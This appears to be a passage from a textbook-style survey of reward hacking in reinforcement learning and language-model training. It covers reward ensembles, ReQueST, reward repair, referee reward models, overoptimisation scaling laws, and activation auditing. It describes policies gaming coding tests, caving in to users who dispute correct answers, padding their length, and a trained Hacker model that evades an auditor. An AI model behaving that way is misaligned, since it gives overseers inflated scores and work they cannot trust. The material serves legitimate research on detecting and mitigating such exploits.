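The features matter most because all the sampled rewards share them. If progress (p) and speed (v) always match in the recordings, the network might merge them into one feature. Every reward would then treat speed as progress, and no choice of weights could make circling look bad. Brown and colleagues list detecting missing features as future work.

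The sampled rewards can also agree by chance or because of the prior. If 4p + v replaced 5.8p − 0.8v in the running-track example, it would fit straight runs just as well, but the agent's three returns would become 20, 15 and 10, and its worst return would be twice the demonstrator's. Disagreement can also go unnoticed, because the 5th percentile hardly changes if only 3% of the sampled rewards score an exploit poorly.

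Separately trained networks don't have to share features, so their disagreements might be more useful. Brown and colleagues trained an ensemble of five on the same recordings, and its mean prediction ranked the idle policy last in all five games, including Seaquest. But in Breakout, the ensemble also rated an agent that scored 2 higher than agents that scored about 400, apparently because it marked down every long game, good or bad. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to imitate an ensemble. Dropout flagged the idle policy in Beam Rider and Space Invaders but gave it a high bound in the other three games.

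For language models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much the members of an ensemble differ in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models. All 25 had almost the same held-out accuracy, but two reward models built on different copies disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new responses was best. Reward models built on the same copy agreed more, much as samples with shared features do.

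An ensemble of five built on different copies worked better than a single reward model. When it chose among candidate summaries, a larger reward model preferred its choices to ordinary summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the average single model. But Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five exploits that the ensemble did not prevent:

- An assistant trained to be helpful put about half its answers in the form of a list, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that form.
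- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and the longest passage they copied from the source also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the line between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The networks in the two-room grid did not do this.

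Later work supports this conclusion and shows that it depends on the kind of error. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, several of them among the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it admitted uncertainty. Disagreement among these models would therefore not reveal that they reward overconfidence, but it could reveal their length biases, because the oldest model favoured wordy answers and several newer ones penalised them. Three of the five came from the same developer's training process, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

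Ignoring responses on which rewards disagree can also improve training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a language model on scores that other language models, acting as judges, gave its responses against a written list of criteria. Training on the average of two judges' scores gave a result of 0.307 on a medical benchmark, compared with 0.338 for the better judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of responses on which the two disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. But in the same paper's tests of single judges, responses grew from about 1,600 characters to between 3,000 and 4,700 under all four judges for which it reports lengths. Adding a length penalty with one of these judges brought responses back to about 1,800 characters without lowering the benchmark score, so much of the extra text was probably padding, which ignoring disagreements cannot remove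 when both judges score it highly.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that this limit applies to any calculation on the scores alone. Suppose three judges each give a response 8. Its true quality may be 8, with no errors, or it may be 2, with every judge 6 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so neither their spread nor their lowest value can tell the cases apart. Adding judges helps little if their errors are correlated. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they reduce the error of the average only as much as

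J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. In the paper's test of real reward models, four were worth about 1.5. Detecting a shared error takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as the ranking of the idle rollout in Seaquest.

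## Asking people about the behaviour that the fitted reward rates highest

In Seaquest, a single label for a stretch of idling corrected the reward, but Brown and colleagues already knew that idling was worth asking about. An operator who doesn't know what to ask about can have a program search for the behaviour with the highest fitted reward and show it to a person. If the person rejects the behaviour, the operator has found an exploit and has a label that helps correct the reward.

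On the running track, a program that could predict how the robot moves might find that circling gets a fitted reward of 5, then show a person a computed clip of circling before any robot had done it. With routine online labelling, people see circling only after the agent has started doing it.

### Searching inside a model of the environment

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a search of this kind called ReQueST. It needs a world model, a program that predicts what happens next when the agent takes an action. A world model usually learns from recordings, which in these experiments came from random behaviour. An optimiser then adjusts an imagined rollout to maximise a chosen score, and a user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. The method could in principle use comparisons as well as these direct ratings.

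The reward comes from an ensemble of four networks that estimate how likely each label is. In the navigation task below, a good step is worth 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. If the networks on average give a step a 70% chance of being good, 20% of being neutral and 10% of being unsafe, its reward is

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.3

so the agent avoids it. No step can earn more than 1, which rules out runaway rewards like the one for circling. But a step that the networks wrongly rate as good can still earn as much as reaching the goal.

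ReQueST generates four kinds of rollout for the user to label:

- rollouts with the highest fitted reward, to catch behaviour that the reward overrates
- rollouts with the lowest fitted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary recordings may lack
- rollouts on which the four networks disagree most, where a label is most likely to change the reward
- rollouts that differ most from those already labelled, which helps early on, when the networks' disagreement is a poor guide to their errors

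An optimiser with complete freedom may produce clips that make no sense to a person. ReQueST therefore maximises

score + λ ln P(rollout)

where P is the probability of the rollout under the world model and a larger λ demands more realism. In Car Racing, a video game shown from above, the imagined clips were incomprehensible even with a large λ. Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real image and restrict how far it could depart from the world model's predictions.

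### Past the goal and into the trap

In the navigation task, a point moves around a square and has to reach a goal region while avoiding a trap. During training it starts in the bottom left corner, near the goal, but in the test it starts in the top right, near the trap.

The reward networks began with a few labelled demonstrations, which contained mostly neutral steps on the way to the goal and a few good steps inside it. The good steps were further up and to the right than the neutral ones, so the networks extrapolated and also rated moving past the goal in that direction as good. The Feeding robot's reward had a similar error, which sent the spoon past the mouth.

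The first rollouts that ReQueST generated to get high reward ended in the top right corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. After a few more labels, the highest-scoring rollouts ended inside the goal and the lowest-scoring ones inside the trap.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that could show the user only what an agent did in the training environment. In one, the agent maximised the current fitted reward, as in online labelling, and in the other it moved at random. Neither agent tended to reach the trap from the bottom left corner, so the user never got to label it. The rewards fitted by both methods still wrongly rated going past the goal as good. They detected none of the unsafe states, and the resulting agents had a failure rate of 75% in the test, which apparently counts runs that ended in the trap. ReQueST's reward detected 100% of unsafe states,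 and its agent never entered one. The results are averages over three runs.

To measure vulnerability to exploitation, Reddy and colleagues used the false-positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward classifies as good. They calculated it on 100 expert and 100 random rollouts with known labels. Of the three methods, only ReQueST reduced the rate to a low level.

Even a low false-positive rate can leave plenty for an agent to exploit. Suppose the square has 10,000 positions, of which 100 are in the goal, and the reward correctly rates all of those as good. If it also rates 99 of the other 9,900 as good, the false-positive rate is only 1%. But about half of the positions rated as good are then outside the goal, and an agent seeks out positions that are rated as good. An operator could estimate this fraction without the true reward or a large labelled test set, by showing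 a person a few dozen highly rated positions and counting how many the person rejects.

The navigation task was a favourable test for ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues programmed its world model by hand, and each query was a single step that could jump from the start to any point in the square, so the search had to choose only two coordinates. They also designed the task so that training and test would differ sharply. When they tested the rewards from the training start instead, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

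They also removed each kind of query in turn. In navigation, leaving out the queries on which the networks disagreed hurt performance, but leaving out the highest-reward queries did not. The highest-reward queries had exposed the navigation error, but other queries could evidently correct it too. In Car Racing, leaving out the lowest-reward queries hurt most, because driving off the road was rare unless the program searched for it.

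Highest-reward queries also show the user what the reward currently favours. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the user keep labelling until the best- and worst-scoring rollouts both look right. An operator without access to the true reward can use this check to decide whether to continue labelling before deploying anything.

### Apples, cliffs and human contractors

The 2019 experiments used only simulated users. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with people. The agent saw a simulated arena from a first-person view and had to eat up to three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the task, it could fall off the edge.

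Most of the human work went into the world model. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe. Rating the imagined clips took ten hours. For each 50-step clip, a contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The contractors rated 500 clips of random behaviour, then 200 clips that an optimiser had produced by maximising or minimising the fitted reward.

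The resulting agent ate two apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST caused between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events in training, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with an unsafe state before training the world model, the agent was about as safe as when they kept those recordings. A world model trained without any falls can still show the agent approaching the edge, which the contractors rated as bad. Removing the unsafe recordings wouldn't work for a robot that holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, because there are almost no intermediate states between holding the cup and dropping it.

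In another version of the task, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward signal. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and mostly ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent learned from the contractors' ratings, which were negative near the blocks, and was the only one that could do the task.

The search could not fix a fault in the rating instructions. Contractors rated the agent by its distance from the nearest visible apple, so the best policy under their ratings was to walk up to an apple and stand there. Showing them clips of an agent standing next to an apple wouldn't have helped, since contractors following the instructions would have rated those clips highly. Rahtz and colleagues instead added a hand-written bonus of 100 whenever the fitted reward dropped sharply from a high value within 15 steps, as it does when the agent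 eats an apple.

Performance levelled off after roughly 250 rated clips. The samples included both random and optimised clips, so the result doesn't show how much the optimised ones contributed.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Another approach lets the agent do the searching and concentrates people's comparisons on what it finds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls its version Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. It starts with a reward that a designer has written by hand and learns a correction, g, for each transition, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows:

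repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

Each round has three steps:

1. An agent trains on the current repaired reward.
2. A person compares rollouts of this agent with rollouts of a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of how people already do the task.
3. A neural network learns g again from all the comparisons so far.

PBRR needs no learned world model, but the agent actually carries out its exploits, so the method suits simulators and other settings where an exploit does no damage.

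The reference policy gives people a different behaviour to compare with the agent's. A person shown two clips of the endless Pong rally would rate them equally, but if one clip comes from a reference policy that sometimes wins a point, the person can express a preference for winning.

A comparison does not determine how to change the reward. Suppose the hand-written reward on the running track is 0.5p + 0.5v, the agent circles for a reward of 5, and the reference policy runs clumsily with p = v = 0.4, for a reward of 0.4. The person prefers the clumsy run. The correction could match this label by either raising the clumsy run's reward above 5 or lowering circling's reward below 0.4. If it raises the clumsy run's reward, the next agent will copy that run, because a perfect run still earns only 1. Lowering circling's reward avoids this problem, because a perfect run then scores higher than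 both.

PBRR favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour. It adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × mean[g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ × mean[g(preferred)²]

Here g of a rollout is the correction summed over its steps. The λ₁ term covers pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly and penalises any correction to either rollout. The λ₂ term covers pairs that the hand-written reward ranks wrongly and penalises corrections to the preferred rollout, so correcting the rejected one adds the least penalty. Both penalties weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the labels can eventually outweigh them.

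Without these penalties, the robot in the tomato-watering grid world made the same mistake as in the running-track example. The reward rose for the few tomatoes that the reference policy watered, and the robot visited those and didn't explore the rest.

### Four benchmarks and thousands of comparisons

The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with known faults in their hand-written rewards.

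| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing at a sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Glucose control | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
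| Pandemic policy | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real governments' policies | 6,241 |

One of several methods compared with PBRR fitted a reward from scratch. It used an ensemble of five networks and requested labels for the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. It could also use the reference policy's rollouts.

After two rounds, PBRR's agents earned a substantially higher true return than those of any other method in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, traffic control, PBRR only matched fitting a reward from scratch. Two rounds took 722 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 3,042 in glucose control and 12,482 in the pandemic task. With more labels, some of the other methods caught up, but their performance often rose and fell from one round to the next. All results are averages over three runs.

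In the tomato task, the reward fitted from scratch to about 1,800 comparisons still contained a loophole. In nearly all of these comparisons, the robot had visited more tomatoes in the better rollout, so the network learned to reward it for being on a tomato's square, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The robot therefore stayed at one tomato and kept collecting the fitted reward.

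PBRR started with a partly correct reward, unlike fitting from scratch. That doesn't fully explain its better results, because another method started with the same hand-written rewards and did worse. That method chose pairs by how much the networks disagreed about them, and its robot was the one that kept returning to the sprinkler. Adding PBRR's penalties to that method closed the gap only in traffic control, so the choice of comparisons also seems to matter.

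The penalties are based on the assumption that a hand-written reward is wrong mainly by being too high. When the researchers changed the tomato reward so that three of the nine tomatoes reduced the robot's reward, PBRR needed more comparisons but still came close to the best possible performance.

### What each method asks of people

A synthetic labeller answered all the PBRR comparisons, with some random errors, because hiring experts would have cost too much. A single round of the pandemic task has 6,241 comparisons, which would take a person more than 100 hours at one minute each. But these comparisons involve only 158 rollouts, 79 from each policy. A person could rank all 158 from best to worst with about 1,000 comparisons, and the ranking would give the answer for every pair.

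Each comparison also covers a complete rollout, or a third of one in glucose control. The person has to weigh infections, economic damage and political cost over a whole simulated epidemic, and the label doesn't show which decision was bad. ReQueST's ratings instead apply to particular moments, and a contractor with no special training can see that an agent is about to fall off a cliff. But they require an absolute judgement of each moment, which Reddy and colleagues acknowledge may not be possible for tasks with long-term effects, such as a sequence of drug treatments.

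### Exploits that the search misses

ReQueST can find only exploits that its world model can simulate. If an exploit depends on a bug in the real environment and no recording shows the bug, the simulated rollouts are unlikely to contain it. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of helicopter aerobatics: a world model trained on recordings of ordinary exploration would not learn how the helicopter behaves in extreme manoeuvres. The clips were also at most 50 steps long. The endless rally in Pong would look harmless in a clip of that length, because the problem is that the rally never ends.

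PBRR can miss an exploit that is better than the reference policy. Suppose the robot has stopped circling and now weaves down the track with p = 0.5 and v = 3, for a reward of 1.75. The reference policy still has p = v = 0.4. The person correctly prefers the weaving robot because it gets further, and the hand-written reward also ranks it higher. The λ₁ term then discourages any correction, even though a perfect run would get twice as far as the weaving robot and earn a reward of only 1.

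*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes the same weakness in a small example with four actions. It also proves that once the agent stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free labels of a different kind from those in the experiments, and the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. PBRR did about as well with an untrained, randomly initialised reference policy, so the benchmarks may contain few exploits of this moderate kind.

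Comparing the agent's rollouts with each other could help, since some weaving runs get further than others. When the researchers made half of the comparisons this way, early results were worse in the tomato and pandemic tasks, and glucose control got worse in later rounds. But the pandemic agent eventually did better than with standard PBRR.

Both methods also depend on how thoroughly the program searches, as the glucose agent's decline after extra training suggests. A long training run needs a search at least as thorough, or the agent may find exploits that nobody has been asked about.

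## Language models: checking one reward model with another

Searching for exploits and showing them to people takes a lot of work when the agent is a language model, because it can write a huge variety of responses and people judge them slowly. There is also no game score to check against. Researchers have therefore often used a referee, a second reward model that scores the agent's responses but isn't used to train it. If the agent is exploiting errors specific to the reward model it trains on, the referee's scores should stop rising.

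### The reward and the penalty for drifting

The policy usually starts as a language model trained to imitate responses written by people. Labellers compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model fitted to their choices gives each complete response a single score.

To limit distribution shift, developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the average of

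fitted reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence here is the one-directional version of the measure that Tien and colleagues used for robots. It compares how likely the policy and the starting model are to write the policy's responses. Software estimates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 40%, the penalty for that token is β × ln(0.4 / 0.1), or about 1.4β, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

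### Summaries that people came to dislike

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise text under a range of penalty strengths and compared the reward model's predictions with people's preferences. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted. With the most optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

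Their reward models predicted ordinary choices reasonably well. One with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) agreed with labellers almost as often as labellers agreed with each other, which was 66.9% of the time. As with the simulated robots, accuracy on labelled examples didn't prevent a policy from exploiting the reward it was trained on.

### Splitting the labels in two

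Asking people to compare snapshots of the policy throughout training is the rigorous way to find this decline, but it is slow and costly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried a cheaper check by splitting their preference labels in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained the policy on one, the training model, and used the other, the test model, only to score the results.

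The policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and test models of all seven sizes scored every policy. In one set of runs, all the policies trained on a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each trained on a reward model of its own size.

The scores from the training and test models agreed closely at first in every case, but later the test model's scores fell below the training model's. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained on small ones eventually scored poorly on the largest. The penalty for drifting could have done little to prevent this. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 0.1 moves the predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%.

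Another of their measurements helps explain why the scores diverged late. When they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, the reward model's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Good responses are harder to rank, and the labelled data contained fewer of them. A policy therefore trains on less reliable scores as it improves.

A gap between the scores can open even while the responses are improving. The policy moves towards responses that the training model rates highly, and some of those ratings are too high by chance. The test model doesn't make the same chance errors, so its score can rise more slowly. A falling test score is much more worrying than a slowly rising one.

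### A large model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores stood in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher score as preferred, and fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of the labels. They then trained a policy on one of the smaller models and used the gold model to track the "true" reward during training.

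The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. α is how much the gold score would rise per unit of distance if the reward model stayed equally reliable. β, which is unrelated to the penalty strength above, sets how quickly that gain per unit shrinks as the policy moves away from the starting one.

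The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in β moves the peak a long way. The values below are invented and use α = 1.

| KL divergence (d²) | Gain if β = 0.4 | Gain if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 148 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 225 | −1.2 | 2.8 |

With β at 0.4, the policy performs best at a divergence of about 20 and has lost all its gains by 148. In the experiments, α was nearly the same for all reward models, and larger reward models had a smaller β. The formula is an empirical fit, and it can't hold very close to zero divergence, where its slope becomes infinite.

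Gao and colleagues connect the two terms to different kinds of error. Suppose a fitted reward equals the true reward plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, each extra point of fitted reward then consists of half a point of true reward and half a point of noise, so the true reward grows more slowly than the fitted reward but never falls. Noise of this kind can lower α, but it doesn't explain the fall in the gold score, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to distribution shift.

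Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty for drifting. At any divergence, policies trained with the penalty had gold scores no higher than those of policies trained without it. The penalty only made them settle earlier, much as stopping the training would have. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, an operator still has to know where the gold score peaks, because the penalty doesn't steer the policy towards better responses on the way there.

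The curve also appears in direct alignment, where developers adjust the language model to fit the preference labels without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula also fitted results from these methods, with OpenAI's GPT-4 judging the responses.

### How much more labels help

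Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more labels helped from there on. They didn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

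√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Beyond a divergence of about ln M, the labels cannot support further improvement, and the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

They tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Curves based on √(ln M) fitted the peak gains very well, though curves based on ln M did almost as well for the smallest model. They picked or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the experiments don't show whether the law holds for training.

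In its simplest form, the law means that 500 times as many labels raise the best achievable gain by only about 40%. Fitting the training reward model to 150,000 comparisons instead of 300,000 would therefore lower that gain by only about 3%, and the other 150,000 could be used to fit a second reward model to check the first.

### When the referee has the same blind spot

A reward model used to check another makes errors of its own. Gao and colleagues print the responses that one of their small reward models scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, it selected "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored that answer 0.48. From 30,000, it selected a muddled answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55. The curves average over many prompts because scores for single prompts are noisy, but averaging doesn't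 remove errors that the gold model makes consistently.

An error that both models share is worse, because a policy trained on only one of them can exploit both. If the labels in the running-track example were split in half, neither half would contain any circling, so both reward models could rate circling highly. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this problem makes their split-label results inconclusive.

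Their project also produced two likely cases. One test paired an honest admission of ignorance with a fluent but subtly wrong answer about US elections, and their reward models strongly preferred the fluent answer. Researchers had written that answer by hand, but the labels covered only text written by models, so neither half of the labels would have contained anything like it.

In the other case, early policies gave much the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising therapy for users who expressed any displeasure. To collect labels about harm, Bai and colleagues had asked people to pick the more harmful response, so the reward models learned little about what makes a reply excellent. Two reward models trained on random halves of those labels would have the same gap.

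They found a sign of the second problem without using a referee. The policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the labelled responses' scores, while its helpfulness scores were well within the usual range. An operator can make this comparison with a single reward model, but a very good policy will also score in the upper tail.

Because a referee can share the reward model's errors, a fall in its score is stronger evidence of exploitation than continued agreement is evidence against it. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the policy is exploiting the reward. Suppose also that the referee misses 40% of exploits because it shares the error, and that its score falls by mistake in 5% of healthy runs. A falling score then raises the probability of exploitation to 92%, while continued agreement lowers it only to 30%. If the referee instead misses 80% of exploits for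 this reason, a falling score still raises the probability to 80%, but agreement lowers it only to 46%, so the operator learns almost nothing from agreement.

A second reward model is more useful as a check the less it has in common with the one used in training. Fitting it to labels from different people or about different kinds of response should help. Building it on a separately trained network should also help, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built on separately trained copies of a language model disagreed more than those built on the same copy.

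### Reading the reward model's activations

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, examine the activations of the reward model used in training instead of consulting another reward model. Activations are the thousands of intermediate numbers a reward model computes to produce a score. Two responses can have the same score but very different activations, so an exploit that can't be detected from the score may be detectable from the activations.

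Their method, ARA, begins with a contest against a frozen reward model. One language model, the Hacker, learns to score highly while avoiding detection. A small network, the Auditor, reads the activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. Its examples of good responses are ones that people preferred in the original labels. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker, but only those with a high value of

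(1 − C) × G

G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the Hacker's, preferred and rejected responses score 4, 2 and 1, G is (4 − 2) / (2 − 1) = 2. C measures whether the activations for the Hacker's response and the preferred response differ from those for the rejected one in the same direction. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. A response therefore looks suspicious if it scores very well for reasons unlike those that usually make people prefer a response.

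After the contest, a new policy trains on the fitted reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate. When the estimate is squared, a response that the Auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues measured three known exploits: giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, writing needlessly long answers, and passing coding tests without solving the problem. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three language models. The results for the other two were similar.

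| | Gives in to the user | Length in tokens | Games the coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Trained on the fitted reward | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a penalty for drifting | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| With a refitted reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| With ARA | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

ARA lowered ordinary performance only slightly. On the first task, helpfulness was 79.2 after training on the fitted reward alone, 78.6 with ARA, and 70.1 with the penalty for drifting.

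A direct test of detection used 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all with high fitted rewards. The reward model's average scores were almost identical, at 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave 0.89 and 0.21. The good responses came from the preference data, and the Auditor had trained on exploits written by the Hacker, so it may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. But that can't be all it learned, because the Auditor also reduced exploitation when a new policy trained with it.

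The Auditor works less well on unfamiliar exploits. When trained to recognise responses that give in to users, it could also recognise needlessly long ones, and vice versa. It did much worse when either of these exploits was paired with gaming the coding tests, with the Auditor trained on one and tested on the other. It then ranked a good response above an exploit only 55% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

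An operator needs access to the reward model's activations, not just its scores. Beigi and colleagues also checked their examples of good responses against a true measure of each task. Without such a measure, the operator would have to trust the original labels or have people recheck a sample.

One of the methods Beigi and colleagues compared with ARA looks for disagreement between reward models. With this method, the rate of giving in was still 47.6% and the rate of gaming the tests was still 36.4%. The team attributes this to biases the reward models shared because they had the same training data, which is the same weakness the referee had.

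### Habits that spread to almost every response

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used outside benchmarks as a different kind of referee. They trained a language model for two tasks, replying to people in counselling and writing short stories. The counselling reward model was fitted to psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model to readers' preferences. On each task's benchmark, another language model judged the results against written criteria.

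In both tasks, training on the reward model alone kept raising the fitted reward while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The counselling score, on a scale from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The story score, out of 100, peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

The policy developed a few habits during training. By the end, about 60% of its counselling replies opened with the same word, up from almost none at the start. Nearly all its stories contained one particular word, whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the reasoning it wrote before answering, even though the reward model never scored that text. For stories, the share of reasoning that mentioned where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Training that favours certain answers can also change the reasoning, because the reasoning helps determine the answer.

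A stock opening is harmless in one reply but a problem when used too often, and neither a reward model nor a labeller can detect overuse when judging replies one at a time. Labellers who watched 1.7-second clips of the Pong rally would have had the same difficulty. Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy that wrote up to four replies in a conversation, with the earlier replies included in the reward model's input, but the benchmark score still rose and fell.

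Their method, Dynalize, looks for such habits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their fitted rewards and can add to a list one undesirable habit that the reward model seems to favour. Another language model checks every new response for the listed habits, and Dynalize subtracts 0.5 points from the response's reward for each one found. It removes a habit from the list once none of the sampled responses shows it.

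With Dynalize, both scores still fell slightly from their peaks, the counselling score from 3.92 to a final 3.80 and the story score from 62.1 to a final 60.5. The language model that described the habits had also judged the benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, so Baldo and colleagues had two other language models judge the same counselling conversations. Both models' scores showed the same decline without Dynalize and at least as large an advantage with it. The evidence is limited to one counselling run with each method, and no people judged the results.

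Dynalize doesn't need a true reward, but its users have to trust the language models to judge which behaviors are undesirable. It also can't detect a behavior until that behavior appears in several of the policy's responses.

### Why refitting failed here when labelling worked in Atari

Baldo and colleagues tried to use the list of habits to repair the counselling reward model. They made about 15,000 new pairs, each with one response that showed none of the listed habits and another that showed at least one. They added these to about 30,000 original examples, refitted the reward model and trained a policy on it. The fitted reward again kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell.

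This could not be seen from held-out accuracy, which was 78.48% for the original reward model and 78.61% for the refitted one. When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with the refitted model, they found 15 habits, which they describe as mostly different from those found with the original. But several are much the same, such as asking more than one question at once or restating the person's words before asking anything. The policy had apparently found some new exploits and kept some old ones.

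In Atari, by contrast, agents recovered from exploitation as long as labelling continued. The most important difference may be that Baldo and colleagues refitted the reward model once and then froze it. Ibarz and colleagues also saw agents exploit frozen rewards in Atari. If so, the two studies agree, and the Atari agents recovered because continued labelling kept correcting the reward as they changed.

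Gao and colleagues' curve gives the same prediction. Suppose developers refit the reward model k times, at equal distances along the way, and each refit makes it as reliable around the current policy as the original was around the starting one. The total gain becomes

d (α − β ln d + β ln k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a policy at a divergence of 148 has gained nothing with a single reward model but would have gained about 6.7 with four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same after every refit, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. It also doesn't apply to a policy that starts over on one refitted reward.

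The labels also came from a different source. In most of the Atari experiments, they came from the game's own score. In the new counselling pairs, the preferred response had to be free of the listed habits and score in the top quarter according to the original reward model. Nobody compared the responses, so any other error in that model could pass into the new labels as a preference.

The number of new labels probably matters less. Under Aouad and colleagues' law, going from 30,000 comparisons to 45,000 would raise the best achievable gain by only about 2%. But that law assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing which responses are good. Labels aimed at a known fault can help far more, as the single added segment of idling did in Seaquest.

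In Beigi and colleagues' experiments with language models, refitting the reward model once on the Hacker's responses cut the rate of giving in to users from 67.6% to 43.1%, but ARA did better with examples from the same Hacker. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to the Auditor checking every response during training, whereas a policy can eventually find a way around a reward model that is refitted only once. But the Auditor was frozen by then, so continual updating can't explain ARA's advantage. Neither study tried online labelling, the method that worked in Atari.

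## Language models: finding the training step at which exploitation begins

A second reward model's falling score can reveal exploitation, but checking whether it fell at the right moment requires knowing when the exploitation began. Several research groups have therefore deliberately built faults into a reward and recorded when a language model started to use them. None of these studies used a reward fitted to human preferences. One used a rubric judge, a language model that scores responses against written criteria, and the others used programs that test the code a model writes.

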